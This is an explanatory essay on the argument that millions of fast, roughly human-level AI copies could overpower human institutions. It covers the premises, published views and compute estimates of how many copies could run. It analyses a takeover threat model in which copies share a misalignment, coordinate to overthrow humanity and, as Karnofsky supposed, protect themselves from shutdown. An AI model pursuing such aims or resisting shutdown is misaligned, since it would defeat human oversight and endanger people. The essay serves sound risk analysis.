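# Catastrophic risk from running very large numbers of roughly human-level AI systems at high speed

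## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Several writers on AI risk argue that AI systems could overpower human institutions without becoming much smarter than a capable person. They say the danger would come from the systems' numbers and speed. A company that has trained one system to do a skilled professional's computer work can run many copies of it at once, and each copy may work faster than a person and never needs to sleep. If the copies worked together toward a goal that nobody had intended, people might not be able to stop them.

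The argument from numbers depends on different and often more mundane facts than the more familiar worry about a single machine far more intelligent than humans. These facts include how much hardware exists and how much machine activity people can check.

### The basic terms

In this argument, human-level AI means a system that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do. It does not need a body or the ability to do manual work. The definition excludes systems far more capable than the best people, because those would raise the older worry about superintelligence.

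Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A copy is one running instance of a trained model. It has its own task and context (the text and files it is working from), but the same weights as every other copy. Inference means running a model. Both training and inference use compute, which engineers count in chips or in elementary operations (FLOP). Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it for a day, so a developer that has just finished training already has the hardware to run very many copies.

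Serial speed is how fast one copy works through a chain of steps, compared with a person. If N copies each work s times as fast as a person, they can do up to N × s person-hours of work in an hour, but only if the work splits into pieces that can be done at the same time. When each step depends on the last, extra copies don't help, and only s affects how long the work takes. A chain of reasoning that would take a person a year takes about five weeks at ten times human speed, however many copies the developer runs.

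Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A shared fault is a flaw that every copy has because they all come from the same training. Misalignment could be a shared fault, as could a blind spot about some kind of software bug. Coordination means that copies act towards a common end, whether they communicate or each predicts what the others will do. Oversight capacity is how much AI activity people and their tools can check well enough and soon enough to stop harm. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it. Takeover means that AI systems gain control that people cannot take back.

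### From one superintelligence to a population

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the older argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In its simplest version, a machine that is good at AI research builds a better machine, which builds a better one still, until the resulting system's abilities exceed ours by so much that human opposition hardly matters. Bostrom called these abilities "cognitive superpowers". They include breaking into software across the world, manipulating people, inventing decisive weapons, and planning well enough to avoid any move that humans could detect and block.

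In the same book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, and this classification fits the newer argument fairly well. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. His example was a mind that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological brain, and so could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

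Copies of a human-level system are by definition not quality superintelligences. They might still amount to a speed or collective superintelligence, since Bostrom's definition of the collective kind doesn't require any member to be exceptional. But a collective superintelligence must far outperform existing cognitive systems, which include large companies, armies and the scientific community. A few thousand capable copies would only resemble an organisation of a familiar size. Whether a much larger population would qualify depends on how well its members divide up work. Bostrom thought collectives did best on problems that split into parts, where members can work on the parts in parallel and check each solution separately.

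Software is a good example of such a problem, and a small version of the collective already exists there. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the AI company Anthropic says that one of its engineers asked its model Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (other instances working on parts of the job) around the clock for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. This is the developer's own account of an experiment it chose to publicise, but it shows that a model can direct more subagents than most software companies have employees, on a task whose parts can be tested by running them.

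Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the case for worrying about such populations in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He summarised Bostrom's argument, then set it aside because he thought the danger does not depend on superpowers. AI systems with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber us and have more resources, because he estimated that the compute used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year. Each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, engineer or trader. Karnofsky compared this to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argued that anyone who would find that alarming should also find a large population of disembodied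 AIs alarming.

The image shows how something without a body could still hurt people. But it understates the AIs' vulnerability to shutdown, because nobody on Earth owns the other planet's power supply. Karnofsky conceded that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he expected a large population of them to find a way to protect itself.

The other well-known description is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He repeated the description in full in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The model he describes can use every interface available to a person working virtually and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. The resources used to train it can run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10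 to 100 times human speed, though slow laboratories or software may limit them. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned (given further training) for particular jobs. The 2026 essay adds a thought experiment in which 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world in about 2027 and a national security adviser has to assess them. In this scenario, the country can take ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes, which is the low end of Amodei's range.

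Amodei's country of geniuses is more capable than Karnofsky's planet. Its citizens are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which puts them above the upper limit in the definition of human-level AI and some way towards Bostrom's quality form of superintelligence. So Amodei's judgement that such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world, if it chose to, does not automatically apply to a population of merely competent workers. He also lists dangers that don't require misalignment, such as a dictator using an obedient country of geniuses to seize power. Those dangers are serious, but they are a different problem because the copies are doing what somebody intended.

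The newer argument replaces one superintelligence with a population of human-level systems. This avoids the contested assumption that intelligence can climb far beyond ours in a short time, but requires assumptions about shared aims and joint action that the older argument did not need. A single agent does not have to coordinate with others, and a sufficiently intelligent one can be trusted to carry out its plans competently. A population of human-level systems would need some source of shared aims and coordination, and its members would make mistakes about as large as those people make, any of which might expose the rest.

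### The argument in six premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers can run very many copies of a human-level system, and can run them fast.
2. Together the copies have great capacity: they can get enough done to rival large human institutions.
3. The copies share a misalignment.
4. The copies can act together on it.
5. People cannot oversee the copies well enough, and soon enough, to stop them.
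6. The result is catastrophic, meaning takeover or harm on a similar scale.

The conclusion needs all six premises, so by this route it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Someone who gave each premise a 90% chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would get about 53% for all six. At 50% each, the figure is below 2%. Each estimate has to suppose the earlier premises true because the premises support each other. Identical weights are a reason to expect both shared misalignment and easier coordination, and the more work the copies do, the more of it people have to check. Multiplying probabilities judged in isolation would probably give too low a figure.

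Karnofsky's essay argues for only some of the six premises. He assumed premises 3 and 4 by asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity, and he put off the question of why they would. He defended the claim that a population of AI systems with those aims could win, by which he meant that everyone could end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained.

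Karnofsky thought this conditional claim was enough to justify worry, because few things could end civilisation if they tried, and anyone proposing to build one should have to explain why it would be safe. That is a reasonable argument about the burden of proof, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is, and it can make the granted premises look like details. For example, one objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so rival systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replied that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That follows if the AIs are all on one side, but otherwise the objection still stands.

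Amodei treated the "if it chose to" as the key question. He rejected both the view that trained systems could never turn on people and the view that training must produce a drive for power. He concluded that misalignment is a real risk, but not inevitable or even probable from first principles. Two people can therefore agree about what a hostile AI population could do and still disagree greatly about the danger.

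### Whether present systems are at human level

All of this assumes a system at human level. The models of late 2026 only partly fit that description, because they are far better than most people at some kinds of computer work and worse than an ordinary employee at others.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, has run something close to a direct test of the definition. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on 17 November 2026, reports a trial in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work and judged them against the standard it expects of an employee. None of the six met it, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. One institute's work is a narrow sample of what skilled people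 do at computers, and another employer might set a lower standard. Still, being able to do a staff member's job is very nearly what "human-level" means, and leading the benchmarks was not enough to meet Epoch's standard for that.

A second way to compare models with people is by the length of job they can manage. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and related success to task length. In the usual form, the probability that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t is

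P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where a and b are constants estimated for each model. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which a − b ln t equals zero, that is, e^(a/b). The horizon for 80% success is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). A horizon of several hours is therefore compatible with a good many failures on jobs of half that length.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The same model's horizon at 80% success is about 4 hours in the version of the chart that the writer Ramez Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

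METR has since revised its tasks. In their update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. Some abilities are still growing exponentially; on the original chart the horizon had been doubling every four months. Abilities that require judgement lag behind. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.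 A likely reason is that developers train models by trial and error against automatic checks, which are available for coding and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction.

Horizons also have problems as a scale of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated them on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The usual assumption holds fairly well outside that range, so the finding is more reason to discount the models' earlier progress than their recent progress.

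Figures from inside the AI companies show weaker performance than the benchmark does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

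Naam used such data to estimate the length of task at which AI systems succeed 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 to 41 times longer. Part of that gap was predictable, because METR's reference times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and METR understood that a specialist in the relevant code might be as much as ten times faster. Naam concludes that the charts are wrong, although he allows that they may be right about the benchmark. This weaker reading fits the evidence better, because the horizon measures self-contained tasks with clear success conditions, and an employee's day contains rather few of those.

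Some users think present models are closer to human level. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick set the standard as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and called Fable 5.2 "almost" there. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control an undocumented miniature keyboard and wrote six games for it. Asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment salespeople. But Mollick also found areas within many tasks where it fell well behind people, hence "jagged" in the title. These are one enthusiast's trials, and producing a newsletter does not show that the newsletter would make money.

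The unevenness matters to the argument because copies with the same weights all have the same weaknesses, whereas people in an organisation differ and so can cover for one another. A developer that runs a thousand times as many copies gets a thousand times as much coding but very little extra judgement. Fine-tuned specialists, of the kind Amodei describes, might fill some of the gaps. Until the gaps are filled, the six premises could come true for some kinds of work well before others, which a single date for "human-level AI" would hide. They could plausibly come true early for breaking into computer systems and a good deal later for running a long campaign against human opposition.

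## How many copies could run, and how fast

The usual way to test the first premise, about the number and speed of copies, is to divide a developer's computing capacity by the amount one copy needs, which gives the number of copies it could run. Published estimates range from a few hundred thousand to several hundred million. Much of that spread comes from different assumptions about how much computing capacity one copy needs, which nobody has measured because nobody has built a system that meets the full definition of human-level AI.

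### Why training pays for so many copies

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word. To produce one token, chips perform roughly two operations for each active parameter (each weight that takes part in processing that token). Training takes about three times as much compute per token, because the chips must also work out how to adjust the weights. So the compute used to train a model on D tokens could run the finished model on about 3D tokens. This estimate doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs proportionally more compute for both training and running.

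To compare AI output with human thinking, Epoch AI assumed in an October 2025 estimate that people think at 380 words a minute. That is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 60 million in a working year of 250 days. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large recent model. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so the same compute could process 60 trillion tokens, or a million person-years of thinking. The total is this large because models need so much training data. At the human rate, one person would take more than 300,000 working years to get through 20 trillion tokens.

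In practice the number is lower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when a model generates text. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about automated AI research, assumed that training achieves 40% of the chips' theoretical capacity, while Epoch assumed 5% to 30% for inference. With those figures, the million person-years shrinks to between 125,000 and 750,000. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of that training is itself inference, so the estimate gets rougher as developers do more of it.

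Even so, developing an AI system costs far more than running a copy of it. Karnofsky compared this to the difference between what Microsoft spent developing Windows and what it costs him to run Windows on his own computer.

### Estimates that count operations

Karnofsky's own calculation, in a footnote to his Cold Takes essay, uses operations per second instead of tokens. He took the framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on how much compute it would take to train and run AI able to transform the economy. He assumed 10^30 FLOP to train the first human-level system and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy at human speed:

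10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is a little over 300 million copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy working for a year without a break. How many copies could run at once depends on how long training took. If training occupied the hardware for a year, the same hardware could run about 300 million copies at once. If training took three months, the hardware must have been four times as large, and could run more than a billion. Karnofsky considered running the copies for a year, and pointed out that their number would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

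Both inputs are uncertain. He said 10^14 FLOP per second was about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run a human-level system, and 10^30 FLOP was about ten times her central estimate of the training compute available in 2036. The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview of the field, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1/2,000 of 10^30. If a run of that size had produced a human-level system that needed 10^14 FLOP per second, the same compute would run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

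By this method, the sooner human-level AI arrives, the fewer copies its developer can run at first. Karnofsky noted that a later date would only make his numbers larger. According to Epoch AI's overview, training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that would close the 2,000-fold gap in a little under five years. That pace may not last. Epoch argued in a newsletter on how the leading developers use compute that continued scaling would require the whole buildout of AI hardware to accelerate, when capital spending on it is already close to $1 trillion a year.

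Present models, however, need much less compute than the 10^14 FLOP per second that Karnofsky allowed, which raises the number of possible copies. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At the human rate of about eight tokens a second, that is roughly 1 to 5 trillion FLOP per second, or 20 to 120 times less than Karnofsky's figure. The compute for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run could then run between 3 and 19 million copies for a year, if the chips were fully used. But GPT-5 falls well short of human level, and a model that reaches it may be larger or may have to think for longer.

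*How large of an army could you make*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses nearly the same method with very different numbers. If X is the compute used in training, Y the compute one copy needs for a year of work, and Z the length of training in days, the copies together do X/(YZ) years of work per day. The essay assumes that training takes 60 days and that each second of human-speed thought takes 10^17 FLOP, a thousand times Karnofsky's figure. For 2050, it estimates about a million copies, each working at 100 times human speed.

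That is as much work as 100 million copies would do at human speed. Over 60 days, it comes to about 16 million copy-years, a twentieth of Karnofsky's total, although these inputs imply a training run some fifty times larger than his. Both estimates of the compute needed to run a copy derive from Cotra's report. Karnofsky went below her central estimate, whereas the essay uses the mean of her distribution, which can lie far above the median because the distribution spans many powers of ten. The essay gives 80% intervals that span three to six powers of ten, depending on the year. Intervals that wide are compatible with a population the size of a town or one larger than humanity, so the headline million is more an illustration than a forecast.

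### Estimates that count tokens

Counting operations is an awkward way to compare machines with people, because the number of operations a brain performs is itself a guess. Epoch's October 2025 estimate avoids this problem by comparing the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day with the number equivalent to a day of human work.

Epoch estimated the first quantity, tokens per day, in two ways. It first used press reports to estimate that OpenAI ran its models on hardware equivalent to 480,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip used as the industry's yardstick), enough for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. It then estimated usage at 20 trillion tokens a day, based on four billion ChatGPT messages of about 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% from software that calls the model directly. The combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reportedly processed about 35 trillion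 a day in July 2025, so the estimate is at least of the right order of magnitude.

The second quantity matters more. If a token from GPT-5 were worth as much as a token of human thought, 19 trillion a day would equal the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, whereas an hour of human thought at the rate above is only 30,000. Measured this way, a workday costs 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's hardware could supply 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches to get 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also tried dividing the same hardware by an estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^15 FLOP per second, and got about 100,000 workers. (Epoch calls this 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but the two figures differ by a factor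 of about 60.)

A digital worker here is a measure of work done rather than a single copy. One copy running around the clock at ten times human speed does thirty eight-hour workdays every day, so fewer than 250,000 such copies could do the work of all 7 million digital workers. These workers are also only partial substitutes for people. Epoch counted what the hardware could do on tasks that GPT-5 can already perform, and said that OpenAI could not fill 7 million jobs.

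Some estimates look alike even though one counts workers and the other counts copies. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million digital employees, almost the same number as Epoch's, but for the compute of the whole world. Each is a running agent that, by the paper's estimate, could produce code and documents 10 to 100 times faster than a person, so together they would match the output of 68 to 680 million people in that kind of work.

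### Estimates that count memory

The newest estimates start from memory because it often runs out first. While a model runs, its chips must hold its weights and, for each copy, a cache of intermediate results for all the text that copy has read and written so far. Many copies can share the same weights, but they can share a cache only for text they have in common, and the cache grows with the length of the text. An agent that works for hours on a large body of code therefore uses far more memory than a chatbot answering one question. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, reports that long conversations strain the chips' fast memory so much that operators move parts of the cache to slower storage and retrieve them when needed.

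*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch report by Li, uses projected shipments of this fast memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or equivalents, manufacturers could build. Li then estimated how many agents those chips could support, using benchmarks of how such hardware serves models and the cost of an agent's time. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents running frontier models, or billions running efficient open models.

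This is the best-supported estimate, because it rests on a supply chain that analysts can track. But it describes what the hardware could run, and hardware takes time to install. Li and Bye warn that building data centres could delay its use, and Epoch AI notes in its data on memory shipments that some chips may never go into service. The estimate is also based on today's agents, so its range applies to a human-level model only if that model is about as demanding to run as a current frontier model.

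Dean also based his estimate on memory, specifically memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read from memory. He projected that the leading AI company would use 6% of its compute in 2027 to run AI researchers. According to his summary, by the end of that year it could deploy about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. These copies are superintelligent, though people often cite the figure in arguments about human-level AI. They also need less compute to run because, in the scenario, AI-led research has by then shrunk the model to a fifth of its earlier size. His detailed table for the same quarter lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which would do about 40% as much work as the copies in his summary.

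The figures for early 2027 fit the human-level case better, because the scenario's systems in that quarter surpass people at coding but otherwise resemble a median human researcher. Dean projects 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second, about 17 times human speed if a person thinks ten words a second, as he assumed. That is equivalent to about 5 million copies at human speed.

| Estimate | Hardware | What one worker needs | Result |
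|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | The compute of one training run, 10^30 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP per second | About 300 million copy-years |
| *How large of an army could you make* | The compute of one training run in 2050 | 10^17 FLOP per second of human-speed thought | About 1 million copies at 100 times human speed |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 240,000 to 8 million tokens per workday | 7 million digital workers (400,000 to about 300 million) |
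| Dean | 6% of the leading company's compute, 2027 | Memory and bandwidth for a very large model | 300,000 copies at about 17 times human speed early in the year; about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times by its end |
| Li and Bye | Memory shipped worldwide, 2025 to 2027 | Capacity to serve one agent on a frontier model | 33 to 171 million concurrent agents |

### One company or the world

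The estimates in the table differ partly because they cover different hardware. The argument from numbers concerns copies that share weights, so the relevant population is the copies of a single model. A worldwide total also includes rival companies' models, which may not share that model's faults.

Epoch found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. It estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the electric power OpenAI had disclosed for its data centres. That would be roughly a tenth of the world's total, which was above 15 million in January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Dean had forecast 18 million for the end of 2025, which was fairly close. A tenth of Li's range is 3 to 17 million agents. If the leading company's share grows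 to the 15 to 20% that Dean expected by the end of 2027, the range becomes 5 to 34 million.

The most defensible estimate seems to be that a single developer in 2027 could run a few million to a few tens of millions of copies, if a human-level model needs about as much hardware per copy as today's best models. That is a tenth or less of Karnofsky's figure, but still more than the 2.1 million workers that Epoch gives for the world's largest employer. A human-level model could easily need more hardware than that. If it needed a hundred times as much per copy, the same developer would start with tens or hundreds of thousands of copies.

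A developer would also have to use all its chips to run that many copies. It needs chips for training, experiments and paying customers, which is why Dean assigned only 6% to AI researchers. But copies that serve customers also count towards the population, and a popular model may run on hardware that its developer doesn't own.

### Exchanging number for speed

A developer with fixed hardware can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. For example, 300 million copies at human speed provide the same total working time as 3 million at 100 times human speed. Fewer, faster copies are better for work that is hard to divide.

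On real hardware, memory prevents a clean trade between the number of copies and their speed. To generate the next token for a group of copies, a chip has to read all the weights and every copy's cache. Reading the weights takes the same time however many copies share the result. A larger group spreads that time over more copies but has more cache to read, so each copy waits longer for its next token.

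Dean worked through an example with 1,000 hypothetical chips of a kind he expected in 2027. Each has 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and reads 720 TB a second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB. After other uses of memory, 11 TB remains for caches, enough for 440 copies that each hold 20,000 tokens of text. To produce one token for every copy, the chip must read the parameters and caches, a total of 16 TB. At 720 TB a second, each copy therefore produces 45 tokens a second.

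At the other extreme, Dean spread the model across groups of ten chips and ran only ten copies on each group. A group can read 7,200 TB a second and must read about 5.3 TB for each step, so every copy gets about 1,350 tokens a second. The two middle rows below use the same inputs.

| Arrangement | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
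| 440 copies per chip | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| 220 copies per chip | 220,000 | 69 | 15 million |
| 44 copies per chip | 44,000 | 118 | 5 million |
| 10 copies per group of ten chips | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

From the first row to the last, each copy becomes 30 times faster but the number of copies falls by a factor of 440, so the total work falls by a factor of about 15. Modest gains in speed reduce total work only slightly, but further gains reduce it steeply. With this model, a copy running on a single chip can never exceed 144 tokens a second, even if it has the chip to itself, because reading the weights alone takes 1/144 of a second. To go faster, the operator must split the model across chips, and then the time signals take to travel between chips begins to matter. Dean assumes in the last row that connections within the group are good enough to avoid this delay. If these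 proportions held for Karnofsky's population, 300 million slow copies could be traded for far fewer than 3 million copies at 100 times the speed.

Tests on real hardware show the same trade-off. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the InferenceMax benchmark, explains that chips produce the most total output when they serve many requests at once, which slows each request down. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis replays the recorded work of coding agents on a system to find how many agents it can sustain per megawatt while each still runs at an acceptable speed.

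The memory needed depends as much on the length of each copy's text as on the number of copies. Dean's example allows 20,000 tokens per copy, but Epoch now assumes 262,000 when it rates chips for agents' work. With caches 13 times larger, each of Dean's chips would hold about 34 copies instead of 440, unless the model's designers found a more compact way to store the caches. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that agents' demands for computation, bandwidth and memory capacity vary substantially with the task and the model, so there is no fixed number of copies per chip.

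Some other hardware trades memory capacity for speed. Cerebras sells a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer. By Dean's figures, it reads 21,000 TB a second, nearly 6,000 times as much as an H100, but holds only 44 GB. A 5 TB model would need about 114 of these processors for its weights alone, at $2 to 3 million each. Somebody who badly wanted a small number of very fast copies could probably have them, for hundreds of millions of dollars per installation.

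### How fast one copy works

The highest estimates of serial speed come from comparing chips with neurons. *How large of an army could you make* estimates that the fastest chips can do about 12 billion operations a second when each must wait for the one before. A signal needs at least half a millisecond to cross a synapse, so a chain of neurons can fire no more than 2,000 times a second. If each firing is equivalent to 1 to 100 operations, the brain does 2,000 to 200,000 sequential operations a second, and a simulated brain could run about 60,000 to 6 million times faster than a real one. The essay says the number should be lower, because of memory and network delays and because programs rarely do everything in parallel that they could, so the range is best read as a physical upper limit that real systems would fall far short of.

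Present models offer a more useful comparison. The same essay cites an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, could process a token in 0.7 milliseconds, and concludes that it would write about 1,000 times faster than a person types. But people think faster than they type, and the advantage falls to about 110 times if the human baseline is Epoch's 380 words a minute instead of a typing speed of 40. Dean's two extremes, 45 and 1,350 tokens a second, are about 3 and 100 times human speed by his own measure. Hardware of this kind could deliver Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed, but running at the upper end would leave very few copies.

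These numbers measure how fast a model produces text, but a model may need much more text than a person to finish the same job. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 needs between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. An agent that generates 100 tokens a second, about 12 times the human rate, would take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours to produce that many tokens one after another. It would therefore work at between about a third and three and a half times a person's speed, well below the 12-fold difference in text speed.

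Agents also have to wait for the software they use. According to 01.me, an agent that operates ordinary desktop software gains little from thinking faster, because menus and windows still load at the same speed. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, the best agent in early 2026 succeeded 72.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and each step took longer as the task went on. Better software for agents would remove much of this delay, since programs can usually take instructions without a screen or mouse.

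The evidence supports speeds of about one to perhaps ten times human speed for agents doing computer work in large numbers, and faster speeds on tasks that need little reasoning. Copies would gain a further factor of three by working around the clock, or up to four if people also take weekends off.

### Whether each copy would cost too much

Much recent AI progress has come from letting models reason at length before they answer or act. If the first human-level system has to generate enormous amounts of text to perform at that level, its developer may be able to run very few copies, even with a large number of chips. *How large of an army could you make* raises this possibility as an objection to its own estimate. Developers might reach human level by running an existing model many times on each problem, which would give them a highly competent system to experiment with before it is worth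 deploying.

Two findings support the objection. A study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reported by Quartz (2026), found that agentic coding uses 1,000 times more tokens than ordinary code reasoning and chat. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) observe that much of the improvement on benchmarks has required more expensive models.

The hourly cost of running a human-level copy depends heavily on how much computation it needs. Dean put an H100-equivalent at about 10^15 operations a second and its total cost in 2026 at $20,000. A copy that needs 10^17 FLOP per second would occupy a hundred of them, or $2 million of hardware, which comes to about $57 an hour over four years of continuous use. At Karnofsky's estimate of 10^14, the cost is about six cents an hour. Both figures assume perfect use of the chips, so the true costs would be several times higher. Epoch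 put a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour. At the higher computing requirement, a copy would therefore cost at least as much as many of the people it might replace, while at the lower one it would be almost free.

GPT-5 fell between these two figures. At $10 per million tokens, it cost $1 to $10 to do a task that would take the engineer an hour. A human-level system that needed a thousand times as many tokens would cost $1,000 to $10,000 for the same task, so few people would run it in bulk.

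The price would probably not stay that high for long. Emberson and Roodman, in a study that Epoch AI published in September 2026, measured the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. Gundlach and colleagues, using older data and a somewhat different set of benchmarks, found that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A price a thousand times too high would fall to the right level in under three years at the 13-fold rate, and in a little over four at the fivefold rate.

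These rates apply to a level of performance that some model has already reached, so they are little help in predicting what the first human-level system will cost when it appears. They are also based mostly on short tasks with checkable answers, and the price of long work that calls for judgement may fall more slowly. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect a small population at first, but a poor reason to expect it to stay small unless human-level AI arrives just as these trends stop.

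Global AI computing capacity has also grown, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Capacity to run agents has grown faster lately. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Their total capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while their capacity for 8-bit operations, a standard measure of raw computing power, grew 2.6 times.

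The gap between the two figures comes from the way Li rates chips. His index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each agent has 262,000 tokens of text in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. Under those conditions, memory and the links between chips matter as much as arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the yearly growth factor and attributes most of the growth to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents by mid-2026 but only half of the raw computing power. By Li's index, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s, the best chips of the previous generation.

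The index measures what chips could do with good software, and in practice they do less. When Epoch checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. This gap affects the level of any estimate built on such figures more than the estimated rate of growth.

Epoch also expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. Nvidia's next upgrade, from the GB300 to the VR200, should increase capacity per chip about 2.2 times, compared with eight times for the last one. But spending is still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and says Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year.

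Multiplying the growth in hardware by the fall in prices would count some gains twice, because better chips are one of the reasons prices fall. But hardware growth alone could multiply the number of copies quickly. If a developer could run 100,000 copies of a new human-level model, and the developer's computing capacity then grew 3.3-fold a year, it could run more than a million copies after two years without any improvement to the model.

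## How much a large number of copies can get done

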